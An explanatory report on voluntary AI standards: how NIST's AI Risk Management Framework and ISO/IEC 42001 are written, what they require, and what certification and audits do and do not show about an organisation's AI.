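# Voluntary Standards for Testing AI: NIST, ISO/IEC, Their Use in Government, and What Compliance Shows

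## What is a voluntary consensus standard, and who checks compliance?

A technical standard is a written set of rules, definitions or test methods shared by many organisations. Standards set the size of a sheet of paper, the strength of a bicycle helmet and the steps a laboratory follows to test steel. Most are voluntary, so a company may ignore them unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

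Standards bodies and governments now write documents of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 and is drafting a successor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, jointly publish a growing series on AI. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI. Governments increasingly cite these documents instead of writing detailed rules, so it matters who writes them and how an outsider can tell whether a company has followed them.

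US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their non-statutory documents. The order did not change the statutory definition, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

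### The five attributes of a consensus body

The US government's working definitions come from Circular A-119, a policy document for federal agencies that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, last revised in January 2016. The circular defines a standard broadly, to include rules and guidelines for products and processes, management practices, definitions of terms, test methods and labels (OMB, 2016). It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles are probably not a standard in this sense, however detailed they are.

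A voluntary consensus standard is something narrower, and the difference lies in how people wrote it. The body responsible must use a process with five attributes:

- Openness. Interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance. A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process. The body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's objections and resolves conflicts impartially.
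- Appeals. A participant with a complaint about procedure can take it to an impartial process.
- Consensus. The body reaches general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after considering comments and objections fairly.

If a standard includes patented technology, OMB also requires the body to have a policy under which the patent owners license that technology on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

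The five attributes all concern procedure. They make it harder for one company, or a group of companies, to write the rules for everyone else, but a standard developed with all five can still be useless, or out of date when it appears. OMB treats quality separately, in a list of factors that an agency should weigh before using a standard, including the level of protection it offers and how far technology has moved since its last revision.

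A 2004 US statute shields standards bodies from the harshest kind of antitrust liability, under which a court condemns conduct without weighing its effects, but only if their procedures have the same five attributes. NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, brought claims of this kind against AMTSO, a body that writes standards for testing anti-malware software. AMTSO and its member Symantec asked the court to dismiss the claims. Contreras (2019) recounts that the Department of Justice intervened in June 2019 to oppose dismissal, arguing that whether AMTSO was a standards body was a question of fact.

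Industry consortia write many of the specifications that computing relies on, but some consortia lack one or more of the attributes of a voluntary consensus body. Where no consensus standard would be effective, OMB says an agency should consider other standards that meet its needs and are widely used in the market, which can include those written by consortia.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001, for example, came from SC 42, a subcommittee on AI that ISO and IEC share. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. National bodies that join such a committee as participating members have more say over its texts and must vote on its drafts.

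A standard begins as a proposal, which national bodies on the committee have three months to vote on. ISO requires a simple majority of participating members to vote in favour, including at least five that will actively support the work and nominate experts. The timeline for ISO/IEC 42001 in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* starts on 26 August 2020.

A working group then writes the text. Its experts serve as individuals, not as national delegates, and revise the draft until they agree on the best technical solution. The parent committee's participating members then comment and vote on the draft, in as many rounds as they need to reach consensus.

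At the enquiry stage, ISO circulates the draft to all its member bodies for three months, and each gathers comments in its own country. The timeline lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the United Kingdom, anyone with a free British Standards Institution account could read the draft and comment on it until 2 January 2023. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 participating members and 20 other countries vote, the draft needs 20 votes from the participating members and fails if any 13 of the 50 countries vote against it. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore help block a text.

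The approval stage is a two-month yes-or-no vote with the same two thresholds. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December. Developing the standard took about 40 months, which is long relative to the pace of change in AI.

The procedure has changed little since. A single rulebook for ISO and IEC came into force on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had told its members in May. It keeps the same sequence, with a preliminary stage before the proposal.

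Consensus in these committees leaves room for open disagreement. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to hold a vote on a proposal for a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. The vote was only on whether to start the work, but the resolution shows that objections from two large countries are not enough to stop a proposal at that stage.

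Once ISO and IEC have published a text, other bodies can adopt it as their own. Europe's standards bodies did so with ISO/IEC 42001, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May 2026. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The WTO has six principles for judging whether a standard is international, which are listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. They overlap with OMB's attributes, but one of them, effectiveness and relevance, goes beyond procedure.

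### What kind of document the AI RMF is

NIST was quite open in drafting the AI RMF. It held workshops, published drafts and took comments from anyone. The AI RMF still falls outside A-119's definition of a voluntary consensus standard because NIST alone decided what went into it. Commenters had no vote, and the text did not depend on general agreement among them. If NIST rejected an objection, the commenter had no appeals process of the kind A-119 describes.

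A standard written by a government agency can still be a consensus standard, because OMB allows an agency that finds no suitable one to develop its own by following the five attributes. NIST instead ran a consultation, which is a different and faster procedure.

The AI RMF does not fit very well into A-119's other main category, "government-unique" standards, either. The government writes these for its own regulations, purchasing or programmes, and the private sector does not generally use them unless it has to. NIST wrote the AI RMF for any organisation that wants it. The most accurate word for it is "guideline", meaning published advice without requirements that an organisation can be certified against. A-119 defines "standard" broadly enough to include guidelines in common use, which may be one reason people so often call the AI RMF a standard.

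Federal agencies have a legal duty to prefer consensus standards to the government's own, but that preference does not apply to the AI RMF. A company that announces its "compliance" with the AI RMF is describing its own interpretation of the framework's advice. An auditor could compare the company's practices with that advice, but the framework sets no threshold for passing.

### Standards for organisations, products and measurements

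Even among true consensus standards, compliance can mean very different things, depending on what the standard is about.

A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, assesses risk and reviews itself. A familiar example outside AI is ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company that meets it has a working process for finding and treating security risks. The standard sets no maximum number of break-ins, so a certified company can suffer a serious one while meeting every requirement.

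A performance standard states a measurable result that a product must reach and lets the maker decide how to reach it. For example, under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops a helmet with a dummy head inside it onto an anvil, and the head's peak acceleration must stay at or below 250 times gravity. The maker can use any foam that achieves this. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards, where feasible, to prescriptive ones, which specify materials or designs.

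A measurement standard describes how to measure something but sets no limit on the result. Under ISO 6506, the standard for the Brinell hardness test, a laboratory presses a hard ball into a piece of metal with a known force and measures the dent. The standard doesn't specify how hard the metal should be. Performance standards depend on measurement standards, since the limit on helmets would mean little if each laboratory dropped them in its own way. OMB expects measurement standards to need less scrutiny from agencies than standards that rest on less objective factors.

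ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO/IEC 27001, is a management system standard. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI-related risks and opportunities across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The text costs 225 Swiss francs.

### Who checks, and who pays

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. It ranges from a supplier's own declaration to an audit by an outside body that another outside body has vetted. OMB expresses no general preference among these options and lets each agency choose what suits its needs.

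A company that sells software for screening job applicants may want its customers to know that it follows ISO/IEC 42001. The cheapest option is self-attestation, in which the company itself states that it meets the standard. This takes some staff time and requires no outside review.

A large customer, such as a bank, may prefer to check compliance itself by sending a questionnaire or its own auditors. This is called a second-party check. The bank pays for the check and is harmed if the software turns out badly, so it has good reason to be thorough. But it may lack the expertise, and every other customer has to repeat the work.

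Certification avoids repeated checks. A software company hires an independent certification body, whose auditors examine its documents and interview its staff. If the company meets the requirements, the certification body confirms this in writing. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so separate firms sell this service. The company being audited chooses and pays the certification body. This gives certification bodies a commercial reason not to be too strict, because a disappointed client can go elsewhere next time.

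Accreditation is meant to counter that pressure. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines whether a certification body or laboratory is competent and, if so, formally recognises it. For AI management systems, it can use ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certification bodies. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, the standard is meant to let accreditation bodies judge competence consistently and to make certificates comparable. Peer bodies in other countries assess the accreditation bodies.

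| Step | Who checks | Who pays | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The supplier | The supplier, in staff time | Whatever the supplier chose to examine |
| Second-party check | The buyer | The buyer, who may recover the cost in the price | The supplier, on points the buyer cares about |
| Certification | An independent certification body | The supplier pays the certification body | The supplier, against the standard's requirements |
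| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The certification body pays the accreditation body | The certification body's competence |

In the last two rows, the party being examined pays the examiner. Only the second-party check is paid for by the side that would suffer from a bad result.

In most countries a firm can sell certificates without being accredited, so a buyer has to check whether the firm that issued a certificate is accredited, and by whom. Even an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, not the software it sells. Schemes for certifying AI systems themselves are less developed. ISO's guidance on designing such schemes, ISO/IEC DIS 42007, is a draft at the enquiry stage.

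## What does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework ask for?

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of that year's defence bill, Congress told NIST to work with companies and other organisations to develop a voluntary framework, which became the AI RMF. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), the agency asked the public for information on 29 July 2021, held a first workshop that October and aimed to finish in early 2023. It published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after two more workshops and two public drafts.

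NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a free 42-page document for organisations of any size and in any sector that develop, buy or use AI. NIST uses "risk" to mean a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The first part describes what makes an AI system trustworthy, and the second lists what an organisation should have in place to manage the risks.

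### The characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST names seven characteristics, several of which are pairs:

- Valid and reliable. The system does the job its makers intended and keeps doing it under the conditions of actual use.
- Safe. It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient. It resists attacks and copes with unexpected events, or at least fails without causing further damage.
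- Accountable and transparent. People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable. Those who run or use the system can learn how it reached an output and what the output means.
- Privacy-enhanced. It protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about them.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed. Its makers have looked for discrimination and dealt with it. NIST warns that a system can make balanced predictions across groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

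NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other traits of trustworthy AI. A system that gives wrong answers isn't trustworthy, even if it protects privacy and is transparent.

The characteristics can also conflict. For example, removing details from medical records protects patients' privacy but may make a model trained on them less accurate. NIST notes that analysis can identify and measure such trade-offs but cannot resolve them, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to resolve trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result.

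### Four functions and 72 subcategories

The second part of the framework, the Core, has four functions. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories. Each subcategory is a statement of one to three sentences, and most describe something an organisation should have done.

| Function | What it deals with | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organisation | 6 | 19 |
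| Map | The purpose, setting and possible effects of a particular system | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and doing it | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The subcategories are very general. Map 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Under Measure 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". An organisation could satisfy either with a single paragraph or a year-long study. About half of the 72 subcategories call for documenting something, and none contains a numerical limit.

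An organisation may use all the Core's subcategories or select the ones that suit its needs and resources, because NIST says the Core is not a checklist. It may also carry out the functions in almost any order once it has some governance in place, although NIST expects most users to go from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage. Since systems and their uses change, NIST wants organisations to repeat the process for as long as a system is in use.

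### The Playbook and the profiles

The subcategories give little detail about method, so NIST publishes an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, with suggested actions for each one. The Playbook is also voluntary, and users can choose which suggestions to follow. NIST planned to update it more often than the framework and to review user comments twice a year.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of uses that could have one. An organisation can also write two profiles of its own. Its Current Profile describes how it manages AI risks now, and its Target Profile describes the results it wants. The differences between them show what work it has to do. NIST doesn't prescribe a template, and other bodies can write profiles too. The US State Department wrote one on human rights. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025)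 described it as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society.

The best-known profile covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released version 1.0 of the framework eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and it barely mentions such systems, though an appendix lists their risks among the problems that earlier guidance could not handle. On 26 July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, which describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for managing them under the framework's four functions. The risks include "confabulation" (confidently stated falsehoods), leaks of personal data, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

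NIST is planning more profiles. In April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, according to a later version of the same web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### An example: sorting disability claims

Suppose a government agency receives more disability benefit claims than its staff can review promptly. It builds a model to read and sort new claims. Those that look clearly eligible go to a fast track, where an examiner decides within three weeks. The rest wait about seven months in the ordinary queue. An examiner makes every final decision, but the sorting still matters because a claimant without an income may fall behind on rent while waiting.

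Govern applies to the agency as a whole, so the agency could write much of the paperwork before anyone builds the model. It would write a policy on AI and keep an inventory of its AI systems that includes this model. It would name the executives responsible for decisions about risk, define the duties of the staff who oversee the model, and train those staff. It would write a procedure for retiring the model safely. If a contractor supplies the model, the agency would also need a plan for what to do when the model fails.

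NIST doesn't say how senior the responsible executive should be, or how many staff the oversight needs. The agency also decides how much attention this model deserves compared with, say, a system that routes its phone calls. (A US federal agency would have further duties for a model like this, but they come from other documents.)

Under Map, the agency would state the model's purpose, the laws that apply, who will use the output and whom it will affect. It would write down what the model does poorly, which might include assessing claims based on rare diseases, because there are few past cases to learn from. It would also describe the consequences of errors. The model can send a strong claim to the slow queue, so that someone waits months for money the agency owes them. It can also send a weak claim to the fast track, which mainly wastes an examiner's time. The agency would estimate how likely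 and how serious each error is.

The agency then has to say how much of this risk it will tolerate. It might accept that one strong claim in 50 ends up in the slow queue, or one in five, and either figure would satisfy Map 1.5. It must also decide how many hours of examiners' time it would spend to spare one claimant a long delay, which depends on what the benefit system is for. NIST expects an organisation to know enough by the end of the Map function to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

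Under the Measure function, the agency would test the model on claims similar to those it will receive and write a report on the results. The report would describe the data and methods used, how often the model made each kind of error, and any risks the agency could not measure. People other than the model's front-line developers should take part in regular assessments, but they can be colleagues from the same agency.

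Suppose the tests show that the model delays strong claims based on mental illness much more often than strong claims based on cancer. Under Measure 2.11, the agency should evaluate and document such results. NIST leaves the agency to choose which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use and how large a gap is too large. Most guidance on designing the tests is in other documents, such as NIST's August 2026 draft on building customised evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

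Under Manage, the agency would record whether the model achieves its purpose and whether to launch it. It would then rank the risks and plan a response to each serious one. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. To mitigate the gap for mental illness, the agency could have an examiner recheck every mental illness claim that the model slows down. To avoid the gap, it could keep mental illness claims out of the model. It could also accept the gap, document that choice and launch the model unchanged.

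NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI. Here, one alternative might be a fixed list of severe diagnoses that always qualify for the fast track. After the launch, the agency would monitor the model, give claimants a way to appeal and keep a procedure for switching the model off if it performs badly by the agency's own definition.

Two agencies could do all of this and still treat claimants very differently. One might wrongly slow down 2% of strong claims and the other 20%. If each set its own tolerance, tested its model and stayed within that tolerance, both could truthfully say that they follow the AI RMF. An outsider would need to see the tolerances and test results to tell which agency serves claimants better. NIST encourages organisations to communicate about the effects of their AI, but no subcategory specifically calls for publishing those figures.

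The documents would still be worth having, because an agency that writes down its risk tolerance before seeing the test results will find it harder to move the limit afterwards. If the model later harms people, an inspector or a court can check what the agency knew, who approved the launch and what reasons they gave.

### The instruction to revise the framework

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policy actions for federal agencies. In the plan, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as NIST notes in its online edition of the framework.

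The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in Version 1.0. Its closest references to climate change are Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, and a few mentions of harm to the planet. The Generative AI Profile has more to remove, since its 12 risks include environmental impacts and threats to "information integrity", which covers misinformation campaigns.

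References to diversity are easier to find in version 1.0. The heading of Govern 3 lists workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility as priorities. Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. NIST argued that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly and so have more chances to notice problems, but it cited no evidence for this. Removing all of Govern 3 would also remove Govern 3.2, which is about defining who oversees AI systems and what their responsibilities are. To keep that subcategory, NIST would have to move it or give Govern 3 a new heading.

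For disability claimants, the treatment of fairness probably matters more than the wording about teams. The instruction does not mention bias testing, so a narrow reading would leave Measure 2.11 in place. But a broad reading could remove it, because NIST's description of fairness refers to "equality and equity". Anti-discrimination law would still apply, but without Measure 2.11 the agency could run every test the framework lists and never compare how its model treats people with different conditions.

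### The draft of version 2.0

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", and asked for public comments. The new name follows the executive order of September 2026 on terminology. The number 2.0 marks a major revision, since under the rules in version 1.0 smaller changes would have produced a version 1.1. NIST had promised a formal review by 2028, so the revision is early.

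The basic structure appears to be staying, because the illustration with NIST's announcement shows the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation that has arranged its policies under those headings may not have to start again, although individual subcategories could change a good deal.

Some of those changes would matter much more than others. Deleting the references to diverse teams in Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 would carry out part of the Action Plan's instruction without changing how systems are tested, whereas deleting Measure 2.11 would weaken the testing. The largest change would be for NIST to set its own limit on risk in Map 1.5 instead of leaving risk tolerance to each organisation, because outsiders could then check whether an organisation met that limit.

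### Can an organisation fail?

Under version 1.0, an organisation chooses which subcategories to apply, sets its own tolerance for risk and judges its own results, so it is hard to see how it could fail to meet the framework. Measure 2.6, one of the most demanding passages, calls for evidence that a system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but the organisation sets that tolerance. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening or the prospect of a catastrophe, but the organisation decides when it has reached that point.

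One commenter made a similar complaint about the draft Generative AI Profile. In an online discussion, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, the commenter objected that NIST treated the danger of general-purpose AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as something that merely needed careful monitoring. The objection applies to the whole approach, because an organisation that only monitors a risk can describe itself as managing it.

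Congress told NIST to keep the framework voluntary, but NIST also had other reasons for writing it this way. It wanted one document that would work for every sector and every kind of AI, and the amount of risk that people should tolerate varies widely between uses. A model that compresses video may need no human oversight, while one that sorts disability claims does. NIST also wanted the framework to fit under the laws of different countries and to be usable by small organisations that lacked the resources to apply all of it.

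AI risk was also hard to measure. NIST wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to do so, and that organisations can game a simple metric. For example, if NIST had ruled that no more than 5% of strong claims may end up in the slow queue, an agency could comply by having the claims model send nearly every claim to the fast track. The model would pass, but it would no longer sort the claims, and the fast track would soon be as slow as the old queue.

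These are good reasons for not having a single pass mark for all AI, but they are less convincing for a profile that covers one kind of use. A profile for benefit claims could specify which errors an agency should count, how to count them and how many are too many, with a second limit on the size of the fast track to prevent the trick just described. The framework doesn't rule this out, but NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests actions without setting limits, and version 1.0 tells organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance where no established guidelines exist. In practice, someone other than NIST has to set the limits, such as a regulator, a large customer or the organisation's own management.

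NIST wrote that using the AI RMF alone would not give an organisation the right incentives, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior leaders. It also postponed evaluating whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. The framework is voluntary, but some US states have since named it in their laws, which gives an organisation's own interpretation of it more weight than NIST planned for.

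Other bodies have tried to turn the framework into something an assessor can check. The Secure Controls Framework is a private catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are specific safeguards an organisation can put in place. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links items in the AI RMF to controls in that catalogue and labels how closely each pair matches. For instance, it lists the category Govern 1 as falling entirely within one control and partly overlapping with at least two others. An assessor can then test whether a company has those controls. A company that passes has met one interpretation of NIST's advice, and another catalogue could use a stricter or looser one.

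## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attest?

Unlike the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard an organisation can fail. A certification body must withhold the certificate from a company that has, for example, never audited its own management of AI. A certified company has shown auditors a working management system in the part of its business they examined, but the auditors need not have tested any of its AI.

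### SC 42 and its five governance documents

SC 42, the subcommittee behind the standard, dates from 2017. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) traces it to a resolution passed at a meeting in Vladivostok. By December 2020 it had published six standards, according to ISO. Five of its documents matter most for how organisations govern AI:

| Document | Contents | Can a company get a certificate for it? |
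|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but accreditation bodies use it to judge certification bodies |

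ISO/IEC 42001 takes many of its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 and refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on managing risk. Like the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 give advice and set no requirements for an auditor to check.

### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is an Indian edition identical to the international text. A hypothetical company can show what the clauses involve. It sells software for screening job applicants and a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and eight people develop and run its AI.

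Clause 4 requires the company to identify its role (here, developing and providing AI), the laws that apply to it, and the people with a stake in its systems, such as employers and applicants. The company must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then sets the boundary of its management system, which can cover all or part of the company.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the company to meeting the requirements that apply to it and to improving its management system. Top management must also make someone responsible for keeping that system in line with the standard.

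Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what is specific to AI. The company sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then estimates how likely each risk is and how it could affect the company, individuals and society, and compares the result with its criteria.

The company must also have a process for impact assessments, which look only at the consequences for people and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. For instance, an employer might take a score meant for deciding which applications to read first and use it to reject people automatically. The company must document each assessment and consider it when assessing risks, but can choose whether to share it with anyone outside.

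Next, the company chooses how to treat each risk. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. Like NIST, ISO lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. If the managers decide that wrongly rejecting one qualified applicant in ten is acceptable, the standard sets no limit that would stop them, though employment law might.

Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence, communication and records. Under clause 8, the company carries out the assessments and treatments it has planned. It repeats the assessments at intervals it chooses, or when it plans a significant change.

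Clause 9 requires the company to check its own work. The company monitors results and runs internal audits, in which impartial auditors, either employees or outsiders working on its behalf, compare what it does with the standard and with its own rules. Top management then reviews the findings and decides what to improve. When the company finds that it has broken a requirement, clause 10 requires it to correct the problem, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

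Anyone who has worked with ISO/IEC 27001 will recognize much of this, because ISO's management system standards share a structure, clause numbers and much of their wording.

### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
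| Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess how a system could affect individuals |
| Life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Make sure people use a system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

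About two-thirds of the controls in Annex A require the organisation to document something, and none contains a numerical limit. An organisation does not have to use them all. It decides which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any, and may add its own.

The organisation records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, a retailer that buys all its AI ready-made might exclude the controls on development. Two companies can therefore hold certificates for the same standard but use different controls, and a reader needs both statements to see the difference.

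Control A.6.2.4, on checking that a system works, probably matters most to job applicants. It requires the company to define and document its testing measures and to specify criteria for using them. The guidance in Annex B suggests setting acceptable error rates, but the company picks the figures. If the software misses the company's targets, the guidance advises the company to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" but does not call for withdrawing the software.

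The company's own targets still constrain it to some extent. Under A.6.2.5, it must ensure that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before release. If its written procedure calls for a bias test before every release, an auditor who finds that it skipped one can hold it to that procedure. A company whose procedure didn't require the test could skip it without breaking any rule.

### From the first audit to renewal

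Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, includes both in a checklist it uses to examine certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The certification body first reviews the scope that the company wants and works out how long the audit should take, based mainly on how many people do AI-related work. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* estimates five auditor days for a team of one to ten people who develop AI. For the screening company, that would mean one auditor for a working week.

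An auditor needs at least 24 hours of audit training and four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection. At least one year of experience must relate to AI, either within those four years or in addition to them. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management systems as a new certification market, and ISO/IEC 42006 allows for this when a certification body selects a team leader. For up to two years after the year of publication, experience of three information security audits can replace experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

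The initial audit has two stages, the first of which deals mainly with documents and planning. The certification body LRQA tells clients in its note *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* that the stage 1 visit usually lasts two days. The auditor reads the AI policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit records, and talks to top management. Someone else at LRQA then reviews the findings before the company can move to stage 2.

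In stage 2, ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch people work and read records.

The auditors examine only a sample. If the screening company released 12 versions of its software last year, an auditor might pick three and ask for the test report and management approval for each. The auditor would not notice if a report were missing for one of the other nine. LRQA warns its clients that audits can miss problems for this reason, and every audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling.

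LRQA includes "functional testing" in stage 2, but describes it as testing controls, committees, risk assessment processes and complaint handling. An auditor may look more closely at the software itself, but the rules do not require anyone to run it on a set of test applicants and count the errors.

A client can also withhold confidential material, including source code and raw data. The certification body must then decide whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it can't, it must tell the client that it cannot do the audit until the client grants access. Some companies could therefore obtain a certificate without showing an auditor their code or training data.

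At the end, the auditors grade any failures to meet the requirements. LRQA calls a failure major if a required element is missing or if the evidence raises serious doubt about whether the management system can do its job. Having no internal audits, for example, would be a major failure. The company would have to fix the problem, and the certification body would have to verify the fix before issuing a certificate. For a minor failure, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

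Some rules address the commercial pressure on certification bodies. The people who audit a company may not decide whether to grant it a certificate. The certification body may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and its auditors may not recommend specific solutions. These rules keep auditors from assessing their own advice, but the company still chooses and pays the certification body.

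A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body must make a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year, except in a renewal year, and LRQA normally makes one every six months. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial one. It covers internal audits, complaints, earlier failures and changes to the system, but does not have to cover every requirement. A renewal audit of the whole management system takes place before the certificate expires.

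The company must tell its certification body without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard, such as new owners or major changes to its processes. Replacing the model inside the screening software would not obviously require notice if the company followed its usual procedure. So a year after the audit, the software may be screening applicants with a model that no auditor has asked about.

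### How the choice of scope limits a certificate

The screening company could seek a certificate for its chatbot alone. Its screening software, which poses much more risk to applicants, would then fall outside the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system in question, so the company could not leave out, say, how it handles the chatbot's data. But the company does not have to include every AI system it sells.

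If the chatbot runs on a supplier's language model, the screening company must consider that dependence in its risk assessment. The auditors check how the company manages the supplier, but they do not audit how the supplier built the model.

Large technology companies also obtain certificates for named products. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat are regularly audited against ISO/IEC 42001. A customer interested in another Microsoft product would have to check whether a certificate covers it. Microsoft makes the Microsoft 365 certificate and audit report available to customers through an online portal. Salesforce names Agentforce, its Einstein platform and Slack AI as the products covered. It calls the result an "accreditation", though it is a certification.

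Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued the certificate. Anthropic called it independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for dealing with AI risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements.

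The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a process for testing its models, but it doesn't show how well any model did on the tests or that Schellman verified how Claude behaves. Danny Manimbo, who leads Schellman's ISO and AI services, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches".

Anthropic's announcement does not state the certificate's scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic support page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the developer API, and directs users of the consumer products to a different page. This suggests that the certificate may cover only the commercial products, but the scope wording on the certificate determines what it covers.

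Each certificate must list its scope, its expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The screening company could describe itself as having a certified AI management system but could not put the certification mark on its software. A certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers, with exceptions for matters such as security. The audit report stays confidential unless the client agrees to release it.

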